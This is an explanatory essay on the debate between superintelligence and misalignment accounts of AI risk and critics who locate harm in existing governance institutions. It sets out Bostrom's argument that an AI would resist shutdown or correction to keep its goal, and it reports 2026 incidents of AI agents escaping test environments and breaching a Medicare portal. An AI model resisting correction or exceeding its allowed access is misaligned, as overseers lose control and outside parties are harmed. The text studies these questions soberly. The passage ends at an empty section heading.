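# The case against centring AI danger on superintelligence and value misalignment, and the view that harm lies in existing systems of governance

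## The two usual accounts of AI danger and the objection to them

People who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually give one of two accounts. The first is that people would lose control of a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The second is value misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what people intend or value, which applies to today's software as well as to future systems. Many critics think the danger lies elsewhere. Some draw on critical social theory, a set of theories that explain how social arrangements produce domination, with the aim of changing them. These critics say the harm lies in the institutions that already rule people, such as benefit agencies, courts, police, borders and employers, whose reach machine learning extends.

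Nearly all current AI is built with machine learning. Engineers adjust the many numbers in a mathematical function until it reproduces the patterns in a large store of past data, and the resulting function is called a model. Given a new case, the model outputs a score (a 7 percent chance that this borrower defaults), a label (this photograph shows a cat) or text, as the large language models behind chatbots do. If the past data include unfair decisions, the model will tend to repeat them. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code terminal.

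### The superintelligence account

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this account in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had already published its two main premises in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). *The Superintelligent Will* uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. This is close to what philosophers call instrumental reason, which is reasoning about the most efficient means to an end without examining the end.

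Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake; *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his book, describes it as a goal to which the agent tailors everything else it does. Bostrom's examples are deliberately silly, such as a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis concerns what is possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. Bostrom thought a simple goal like sand-counting would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

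According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is survival. An agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so even a machine with no fear of death has a reason to stay in operation. Another is keeping its present goal, because an agent whose goal is changed will no longer work toward the old one.

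The worry follows from combining these two ideas. If people build a machine that plans far better than they do, its intelligence does not guarantee that it shares their goals. Whatever its goal is, it has some reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or correct it, and they may fail because it plans better than they do. The feared result is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument does not assume malice. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that critics keep rebutting an "evil" machine that no serious expert expects, when the problem is a very capable system with goals that do not match ours.

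### The misalignment account

Alignment is the work of closing the gap between what a system pursues and what people want from it. Bostrom's scenario is an extreme case of that gap, but the gap can exist without superintelligence. For example, a hospital may want to find the patients who most need extra care. Its records contain no measure of need, so its engineers fit a model to past spending on each patient as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Patients who could rarely get to a doctor have cost the hospital little, so the model gives them low scores however ill they are. The model predicts spending well but misses some of the patients the hospital wanted to find.

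*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, in which it also accounts for externalities, the effects on everyone else. A lender's model that identifies the borrowers most likely to accept ruinous terms is directly aligned but socially misaligned. The paper treats perfect social alignment as unattainable, and norms, laws, markets and technical architecture as sources of partial remedies.

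### Two meanings of "governance"

In most writing on AI, governance means rules for AI and is usually called AI governance. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) defines it as creating and enforcing rules for the safe development and deployment of AI systems. The risks it lists for governance to reduce range from discrimination and lost jobs to threats to global security.

A governance system, in this argument, is the set of institutions and procedures through which people are ruled and sorted. AI is a tool used by whoever rules them. The term can be confusing because it also refers to the oversight of AI. A 2023 open letter, for example, called for "robust AI governance systems", by which its signatories meant regulators and auditors for AI companies.

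An everyday governance system might use a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. Suppose a benefit office receives 10,000 claims a month and has the staff to investigate 500. It buys a model fitted to old fraud cases, which scores every claim, and investigators stop payments on the 500 highest-scoring claims while they look into them. Some of those claimants are false positives, honest people whom the system has wrongly flagged, and they may miss their rent as a result. The model only ranks the claims, while the office decides what counts as fraud, how many people to investigate, whether payments stop in the meantime and who has to prove what. Systems of this general type are common. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* refers to a list of about 50 applications in which machine learning is the basis for decisions about individuals.

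### The four claims

Critics often make four claims together, but a person can hold any one of them and deny the rest without contradiction.

The most sweeping objection is that superintelligence is a confused or remote idea. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball criticises a closely related idea, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person. He calls it an arbitrary bundle of human abilities that happen to be technically achievable and commercially useful. Someone could agree with Ball without objecting to welfare offices or courts. Milton Mueller, a scholar at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea of an AI apocalypse partly because computation needs energy and space. But TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar* reports that he expects existing institutions to cope with much of what AI does, with copyright law, for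 instance, covering the use of scraped text.

Another claim is that misalignment is the wrong diagnosis. The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?* objects that the idea presents AI companies as guardians against rogue machines, when they also develop systems that may do harm. The article grants that alignment research may be useful. If a border service orders a model to single out travelers from one country for searches, and the model does so, it is doing what its operator wants, and the policy is what harms the travelers. The hospital's model, by contrast, did damage because its proxy differed from its purpose, and misalignment would be the right word for that even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

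The location claim holds that the main harm of machine learning lies in the governance systems that use it. This could be true even if superintelligence is ten years away, since an honest claimant who loses her benefits has lost them either way. But if fraudsters with cloned voices did more damage than all benefit offices and police forces combined, the claim would be false even if superintelligence were a fantasy. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* comes close to this last position, expressing skepticism about "p(doom)", the habit of putting a probability on catastrophe, and concern about criminals and non-state groups as well as governments.

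Finally, the distraction claim is that warnings of extinction by AI draw attention and resources away from present harm. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes talk of superintelligence as a sleight of hand that turns questions about corporate accountability and biased algorithms into abstract puzzles. The claim does not depend on whether the warnings are true. Accurate warnings can still divert resources from present harm, and a false warning might draw attention to that harm if frightened voters started to demand rules for every kind of AI, including the systems used in benefit offices.

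### From the 2023 letters to the dispute of 2026

The quarrel became public in the spring of 2023. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, but its most quoted concern is "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It has more than 31,000 signatures. The works it cites as evidence of risk include Bostrom's book and a 2021 paper on the limits and dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots".

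The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" did not welcome the letter's citation of their paper. They replied on 31 March on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But in DAIR (2023) they wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and they listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that fear of imagined digital minds came from longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future, and that it drew attention away from these harms.

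The reply makes the distraction claim outright. Its version of the location claim is looser than the one defined above, since it puts most of the blame on the companies that build the systems. It does bring up state power in its list of people who should have a voice, which starts with immigrants who face "digital border walls".

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported it on 30 May. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misuse and misinformation as immediate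 risks to deal with alongside the threat to human existence.

The dispute intensified again in September 2026, after a summer of reports that AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies. On 8 September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* quotes his charge that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him within minutes and put the risk of extinction over the next decade above 10 percent, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television the next day. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

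Critics objected just as quickly. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that AI already does harm and said that constant attention to the end of the world had made things worse. Gebru criticised the voluntary safety standards that President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed on 29 September as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In her interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she said the companies were advertising their products as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves and escape liability under existing law.

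Neither side had changed its position by early December. Coxon told the New York City Council on 5 October that loss of human control was more likely than not on the current path (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). In late November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote in a post that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams covered the post alongside renewed calls in Congress for a ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed in a September bill. It also quoted the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein's reply: "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists." According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), the federal government still relies on voluntary arrangements under which developers let intelligence agencies examine new models before release.

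Sanders called AI a national emergency on 2 December. The newest alarm is that AI may soon break the encryption that protects banks and governments, a narrower danger than extinction. *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate*, a TechCentral.ie column, takes this danger seriously but finds no convincing evidence for a superintelligence that wipes out life.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

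Judging whether superintelligence is a confused or remote idea requires arguments about the concept and evidence of what AI systems have come to do. Courts and audits can't settle the question, and polls of researchers help only a little because they record opinion. For example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median researcher in one survey saw something like a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

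Public inquiries and court rulings are strong evidence about particular cases. Judges and inquiry chairs can often compel documents and testimony, so they can establish who chose to use a model, what officials knew, how many people they hurt and whether they broke the law. These findings bear directly on the location claim. But inquiries follow scandals, so they do not show how often similar systems work tolerably well. They also cannot compare the harm they find with harm that has not happened yet, and the location claim needs some such comparison because it includes the word "main".

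A statistical audit compares a model's outputs with what later happened, or with what the model was supposed to measure. It can show how many false positives a system produces, whether they fall more heavily on one group, and whether the system relies on a bad proxy. Audits can therefore help test whether a harm came from misalignment, meaning a gap between the system's target and its purpose. They reveal much less about why an agency wanted the system.

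A good incident report on an AI agent can establish that the agent did something its operators had forbidden. People often dispute whether to blame the agent or those who set up the test, and even an undisputed incident does not show that superintelligence is possible.

The distraction claim needs two kinds of evidence. Studies of papers, policies and funding can show whether work on present harm shrank as talk of extinction grew, but not whether one caused the other. Experiments can test for cause by showing randomly chosen people a warning of extinction, showing others something else, and asking both groups how much they worry about present harms such as biased algorithms. The results apply to the people in the experiment and to the hour or so after they read the text, so they are limited evidence of how a minister would divide a budget.

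## Arguments that superintelligence is the wrong object of concern

Critics who call superintelligence a confused or remote idea make several independent arguments. Some reject the concept of intelligence behind Bostrom's scenario. Others accept the concept but doubt that a machine could improve itself as fast as the scenario requires. Some researchers think people have misjudged what kind of thing a large model is, and others think people have misjudged how quickly any technology changes the world. AI systems improved a great deal while these critics were writing, which has weakened some of the arguments much more than others.

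### Intelligence as a single quantity

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made this argument for years, and he spent the autumn of 2026 defending it against the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", a forecast with one ending in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and he repeated his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous.

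Pinker argues that any real intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He says people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to machines, and keeps rising until the machine knows everything. If he is right about how intelligent systems work and learn, there is no such scale for a superintelligence to top.

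*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, disputes the treatment of intelligence as a single measurable amount. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, then extended the line to AGI by 2027. Such a line is meaningful only if each step adds an equal amount of the same thing, as degrees on a thermometer do. School grades don't work like that, because a child changes in different ways on the way to high school. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane also finds the idea of intelligence problematic. He argues as well that AI systems are just computers and have no minds, but that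 is a separate matter, since a machine could plan very well without one.

Alexander replied in an open letter of his own that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that his case needs no more philosophical a claim than that. He cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variance in AI models' scores on a benchmark, whether it tests grammar, trivia or software engineering. He also recalled a joke paper from 2017 that "proves" machines can never be larger than people, because size has many dimensions and a snake is long but not tall. His point was that "bigger" is vague when comparing a tall thin man with a short fat one, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than either.

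The 80 percent figure is good evidence that skills have risen together in the models companies have built so far, but weaker evidence about models not yet built. Most existing models share much the same design, and the larger ones were trained with more data and computing power, so their scores would tend to rise together even if no single faculty produced them. But Alexander's argument doesn't need a single faculty, because a system that outdid people at planning, hacking, persuasion and engineering would be dangerous whether or not those skills had a common cause. The cruise ship comparison works for the same reason.

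The argument often came with a forecast that AI progress would be limited, which has fared poorly since 2022. In that year Pinker, the psychologist Gary Marcus and others discussed GPT-3 by email with Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalled that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two, a problem that GPT-4 could later solve. By Alexander's account, Pinker had guessed that larger models would keep failing in this way, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

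Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts OpenAI's newest released model at 167. Alexander adds that an unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow. OpenAI had claimed this only weeks earlier, and Alexander treats it as settled, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

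Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter. The models' progress does not refute his view that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms. But the reassurance came from his lower forecast of their capabilities, so a critic who drops that forecast can no longer offer the same reassurance.

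One of Pinker's points holds up better. If knowledge comes from observation and experiment, even a superb chemist has to wait for the results of animal tests and drug trials, however well they reason. This limits how fast a superintelligence could learn, but not how much it might eventually know.

Milton Mueller, the Georgia Tech scholar who expects existing institutions to cope with most of what AI does, also rejects the idea of unlimited general intelligence. His 2025 paper on AGI treats it as one of three fallacies, along with the beliefs that machines will form their own wants as people do and that a superior intellect would have unlimited power over the physical world. Pinker similarly argues that doom scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is meant to answer that objection, since it does not assume that an AI wants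 to dominate.

The point about physical power is stronger, and people who worry about AI often accept it. Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* argues that an AI could safely dispense with humanity only if it controlled an entire automated chain of production, from mines to chip factories to robots. The newsletter calls this scenario "worth worrying about" but not immediate, because robotics is still rudimentary and AI will need people to act for it for years. "AI 2027" also includes this step, though it assumes extraordinarily fast construction. In a passage quoted in Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases its biological weapons.

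### The conditions for an intelligence explosion

Pinker has a more general complaint about such scenarios. People who fear AI, he wrote in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted with approval, build a chain of reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, had already written out the chain in Bostrom's book as a series of propositions. Seven of them carry the main argument:

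- An intelligent system will try to increase its own intelligence, because that helps with almost any goal.
- Machines are easier to improve than brains.
- The rate of improvement equals the effort put into it divided by the difficulty.
- A system that works on itself therefore improves faster and faster, if the difficulty is low enough.
- Such a system would probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a technological lead to dominate the world.
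- A system with that advantage decides humanity's future.
- Its goals are unlikely to match human values.

The more propositions an argument needs, the less likely they are all to be true. If each of the seven had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, all seven would be true only about 21 percent of the time. This is an illustration, because the propositions are not really independent and a disaster could also come about in some other way. By Pinker's account, Alexander's own estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from one in five to one in three, and 21 percent falls within that range. Critics therefore have to challenge a particular proposition, since counting assumptions is not enough to dismiss the worry.

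Benthall goes after the acceleration. Bostrom's formula for it is

dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is the rate at which it grows, O is optimisation power, meaning the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, meaning the system's resistance to improvement.

If the system does all the work of improving itself, the optimization power applied to it (O) is proportional to its intelligence (I). If recalcitrance (R) stays constant, the growth rate is also proportional to I, and the result is the exponential growth called the intelligence explosion. For example, a system that starts at 100 units of intelligence, with O equal to I and R fixed at 10, gains 10 units a year at first, but reaches about 272 units after ten years, 739 after twenty and more than 14,800 after fifty.

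Recalcitrance could instead rise in proportion to intelligence, so that R equals I divided by 10. The system again starts at 100 and gains 10 units a year, but the two I's cancel, so that rate never changes. It reaches 200 after ten years and only 600 after fifty. Benthall, who points out that Bostrom does not mention this possibility, gives a plausible reason for recalcitrance to rise: a system makes the easy discoveries first and must then search longer for each new one.

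In an intermediate case, where recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence, the same system reaches 1,225 after fifty years, twice the linear result but far from an explosion. If recalcitrance instead falls as the system grows, perhaps because a cleverer machine finds shortcuts, growth is faster than exponential. The formula does not determine which case is the real one.

To examine how far a machine could improve itself, Benthall looks at prediction, a skill that nearly every other kind of planning needs. He models the machine as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with some degree of belief in each hypothesis (its prior) and revises those beliefs as data come in. He considers four ways it might improve. It could calculate its revisions more accurately, until they are exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently choose a better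 prior, because the prior is by definition what it believed before it had evidence. It could collect better data, but only by dealing with the world outside itself. Benthall concludes that a machine rewriting its own code would soon exhaust the improvements this allows and would need faster hardware and better data, both of which may get harder to find. He describes this as "not a decisive argument".

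He is right to be careful. We can conclude little from a limit on accuracy unless we know how far today's systems are from it, and they may be very far. The claim about priors is true of the idealised reasoner but a poor guide to engineering, since researchers choose a model's design by trying many and keeping what works, and a machine could do the same. The analysis also doesn't rule out a machine earning money and buying hardware. It does usefully show that an intelligence explosion depends on outside supplies, which can be slow to arrive and which people can sometimes withhold.

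Benthall's analysis also partly weakens the objection that intelligence is not one quantity. He observes that, for an intelligence explosion, a machine only has to be good at the tasks that go into improving intelligence. It does not have to exceed people "in virtually all domains of interest", as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.

AI progress as of 2026 is compatible with either an intelligence explosion or continued linear growth. Epoch finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which looks like Benthall's harmless straight line. But Benthall complains that Bostrom never says in what units to measure intelligence, and an index can show a straight line where another measure of the same models would show a steepening curve. The formula also predicts linear growth, even when recalcitrance is constant, if people do most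 of the work of improving AI and their effort is steady. The explosion would begin only once the machines' own contribution outweighed that of the people.

Altman's rule of thumb suggests that recalcitrance rises. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal gain takes a fixed multiple of the resources needed for the one before, perhaps ten times as much computing. Developers have kept up a steady pace by spending vastly more, which they can't do indefinitely. Extra intelligence may also be worth less and less to its owner. The writer Richard Hanania discussed this idea with Pinker by email in *pinker on alignment and intelligence*.

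Even if Benthall is entirely right, he rules out only a sudden takeoff. A machine that improves at a steady rate will still pass the human level if it keeps improving for long enough. Alexander relies on this slower route in his letter, arguing that companies will use the process that produced GPT-6 to build its successors, and that nobody has given a good reason why the improvement should stop just short of people. Gradual progress would leave more time to notice trouble and respond. That is a reason to be less frightened of superintelligence, but it does not make superintelligence the wrong thing to think about.

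### Large models as social technologies

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi object to thinking of AI as a mind at all. They made the case in *Science* in 2025 with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, and Farrell and Shalizi returned to it in a 2026 essay, *AI as Social Technology*.

Farrell and his colleagues start from how a large model is made. Engineers fit it to an enormous body of text that people wrote, and it then produces summaries and recombinations of that text for other people to use. Markets and bureaucracies also condense what many people know into a form that strangers can act on. When a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and a manufacturer on another continent uses less of it without hearing about the flood. A bureaucracy reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes on a form, so that an official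 who has never met the family can decide its case. Farrell and his colleagues conclude that large models belong with markets and bureaucracies, and that people should ask the same questions about them, such as what information they discard and who gains power from them. On this view, people who ask whether a model will wake up and take over misunderstand what kind of thing it is.

This is a persuasive description of a model fitted to text. It explains why chatbots can answer questions on so many subjects and why their answers can be so conventional. It also doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Better models would condense information better, just as a modern stock exchange handles more information than a village market.

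The inference that there is no agent to worry about is less secure, especially after the events of 2026. Developers now train models not only on text but also by trial and error on tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that has to run, and reward whatever succeeds. A system trained this way can find solutions that nobody wrote down. If the Navier–Stokes result holds up, it will be a striking example, because no existing text contained the answer. Developers have also given models tools and long assignments. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk describes the July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents got out of a closed test environment and went looking for help with the test.

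Farrell and Shalizi could fairly reply that bureaucracies and firms act too. A ministry pursues targets, resists reform and does things that none of its officials intended, and people have had centuries of practice at restraining such bodies. The comparison with AI would then still hold, but calling something a social technology would no longer show that it is tame.

### AI as a normal technology

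The most developed alternative to the superintelligence account is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new capability affects the world only after someone turns it into a product, organisations adopt the product, and they rearrange their work around it. The speed of each step depends on people and institutions. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors at first, when owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left everything else where it was. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own small motor. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, regulators and liability slow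 adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform society over decades, with time to correct errors, and that a sudden leap to superintelligence is a poor basis for policy.

Better benchmark scores do little to weaken this argument, because one of its premises is that AI systems become capable of tasks well before people use them for those tasks. A model can pass the bar exam years before any law firm reorganises around it. The argument also distinguishes intelligence from power, since a system has only the power that people hand over or fail to protect. This applies Mueller's point about the physical world to organisations.

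The argument from slow adoption has two weaknesses. First, AI companies can adopt their own products much faster than a hospital can, because no regulator has to approve a model that helps to write the code for the next one, and the staff already know how to use it. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore not prevent the feedback in Bostrom's formula, although it would limit the data and physical resources available for it. Second, an agent can break into a computer whose owner never adopted it. The Hugging Face incident counts against any version of the argument that relies on institutions to control how AI is used. Narayanan and Kapoor put much of their trust in ordinary security and monitoring, so they can treat such an incident as a failure of known precautions. That reply will continue to hold only if the precautions improve as fast as the agents do.

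Institutions also do not always adopt AI carefully. The IT之家 report says that Pinker failed to foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products. Officials can be hasty too, particularly when the people a mistake would harm have no say in the purchase. A benefit office can start ranking claimants with a simple model long before it has any way to correct the model's errors.

"AI 2027" and the normal-technology account make opposite predictions, so time will help to judge between them. When published, "AI 2027" gave 2027 as the single most likely year for its scenario, with median estimates somewhat later. If most organisations are still working out how to use the models they have in 2030, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about a great deal, though that would not prove that superintelligence is impossible.

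### Where these critics place the danger instead

None of these arguments depends on a premise about benefit offices, courts or borders, so rejecting superintelligence as the object of concern does not establish that harm lies in existing systems of governance. Critics who reject the focus on superintelligence disagree about what to fear instead.

Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations no one else can understand. He thinks the response to their warnings should challenge the framing, and that arguing over probabilities misses the point. He quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which insiders are readily believed and critics are given a place in the sceptics' corner. Advances in AI capability would not undermine this argument,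 but it cannot show that the insiders are mistaken, since a self-interested warning may still be correct.

Pinker worries more about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and agents without proper constraints, and he favours careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal shows the real danger is "a mundane one", and that the laboratories make it worse by fixating on a machine god. In Mounk's interview, Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, likens extinction by AI to an alien landing and calls it "a made-up risk". He takes biological warfare seriously, and possibly nuclear war. Kaplan has argued at times that something like AGI may already exist, so evidence of more capable models does not weaken his argument.

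Mueller worries about overregulation and sees sweeping rules for AI as a mistake that follows from the myth of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this concern. They warn that trying to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands would concentrate power, and they would rather make society resilient to failures and attacks. Benthall wants to focus on policy about who may collect and store data.

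People who disagree about superintelligence can still want similar policies. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it, though they differ over what AI is.

Of these critics, Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the view that harm lies in existing systems of governance, because they also object to using machine learning to decide what happens to individuals. But they base that objection on how such systems have performed in the institutions that use them, and it would be just as strong if superintelligence were a year away.

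## Arguments that value misalignment is the wrong diagnosis

Critics who call misalignment the wrong diagnosis are concerned with systems that do what their owners want and harm other people in the process. The hospital model that scored patients by their past spending is a different case, because it didn't do what the hospital wanted.

### Aligned with whom?

*Aligned with Whom?* makes this complaint precise by distinguishing direct alignment, with the operator's goals, from social alignment, with the welfare of everyone affected. The difference is the costs and benefits that fall on third parties without their agreement.

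In one of the paper's examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and the model also makes politics more polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the model has done what he wanted and the failure is social. The software and its effects are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell the two failures apart by examining the code.

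A benefit office that uses a model to detect fraud shows how far an operator's interests can diverge from everyone else's. In an example with invented numbers, the model flags 100 households and is right about 20 of them.

- The agency recovers 1,000 from each correct flag, or 20,000.
- It pays 50 to review each of the 80 wrong flags, or 4,000, which leaves it with a gain of 16,000.
- Each wrongly flagged household loses 500 while its payments stop, or 40,000 in all.
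- The gain of 16,000 minus the 40,000 leaves a net loss of 24,000.

The model serves its operator well, and the 40,000 never appears in the agency's accounts. The agency could also remove the net loss without changing the model. If it kept paying people while it reviewed their claims, and this cut the loss to 100 per wrongly flagged household, the same 100 flags would produce a net gain of 8,000. This supports the critics, but a more accurate model would also help. If 60 of every 100 flags were correct, the agency would gain 58,000 and honest households would lose 20,000, even if the agency still stopped payments during reviews.

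This simple sum counts 500 lost by a family with no savings as equal to 500 gained by a government department. It gives no weight to the wrong of accusing honest people, which many would object to even if the total were positive. It also leaves out any fraud that the model deters, any harm the office would have done without a model, and the fraudsters' loss of the 20,000 that the agency recovers. Giving that loss equal weight would bring the net loss to 44,000.

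Economists have more careful ways to add up welfare, but they must still choose among them. A utilitarian gives everybody's welfare equal weight, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls looks only at the person who is worst off. Voting does not settle the matter, because one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that any method of combining people's rankings that meets a few reasonable conditions either runs into problems of this kind or lets one person dictate the result. *Aligned with Whom?* therefore settles for a partial ranking. People who disagree about most things may still agree that an office shouldn't discriminate against minorities, and rights are one way to record such agreements.

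Researchers who work on alignment often skip these questions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read and annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, often a person's choice between two answers from a model. A developer can learn from such a choice what the rater likes, but little about what a third party would lose. The sample probably exaggerates the pattern, since the team found the papers by following citations to four well-known papers, most of them about training models on human feedback.

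### Misalignment as a question of governance

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes "for whom?" part of the definition of misalignment. The starting point is what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, hands a task to an agent, such as a manager, who may not do it as the principal would wish. LaCroix puts an AI system in the manager's place and describes three ways for the arrangement to go wrong:

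- **Objectives:** the goal written into the system differs from the principal's real goal.
- **Information:** the principal cannot see or check what the system is doing.
- **Principals:** the system serves some people's goals at the expense of others'.

Progress on one of these problems does not guarantee progress on the others. The hypothetical fraud model targets real fraud, and the agency knows how often it errs. A conflict between principals remains because the claimants had no say in whether their payments would be stopped.

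Predictive policing, in which police send patrols where a model forecasts crime, goes wrong in all three ways. Nobody can measure future crime, so the model learns from past arrests, which reflect where police have been more than where crime happened. Developers, police and residents know different things about the data. The residents of heavily policed districts have the most at stake and the least access to the model. A programmer could correct the model's objective without giving those residents any way to challenge a patrol.

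LaCroix concludes that alignment is "fundamentally a problem of governance rather than engineering alone". Governance here means the institutions that set a system's objectives, inspect it and hear complaints about it, which is close to the usual sense of AI governance. Each kind of failure needs its own institutions: liability rules and safety reviews for bad objectives, audits and incident reports for missing information, and public consultation for conflicts between principals. The aim is to manage misalignment indefinitely, because on this account no general-purpose system can be fully aligned with everyone it affects. LaCroix contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a narrow and well-defined aim over which few people's interests conflict.

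Some philosophers think people will never agree on the principles an AI system should follow, so they hope to avoid the conflict by having people agree on a fair procedure for choosing them. LaCroix accepts that this could reduce disputes over authority. But a system whose principles were chosen this way may still optimise for a poor proxy or work in ways its overseers can't inspect.

The word "alone" matters in LaCroix's conclusion because bad objectives and missing information are partly engineering problems, and LaCroix says the framework complements technical work. LaCroix also claims that the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle to measure for sufficiently complex objectives. Even if that is true of an objective as broad as public safety, an auditor can still count wrongful stops, and an institution needs such counts to manage anything.

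### The economy as the source

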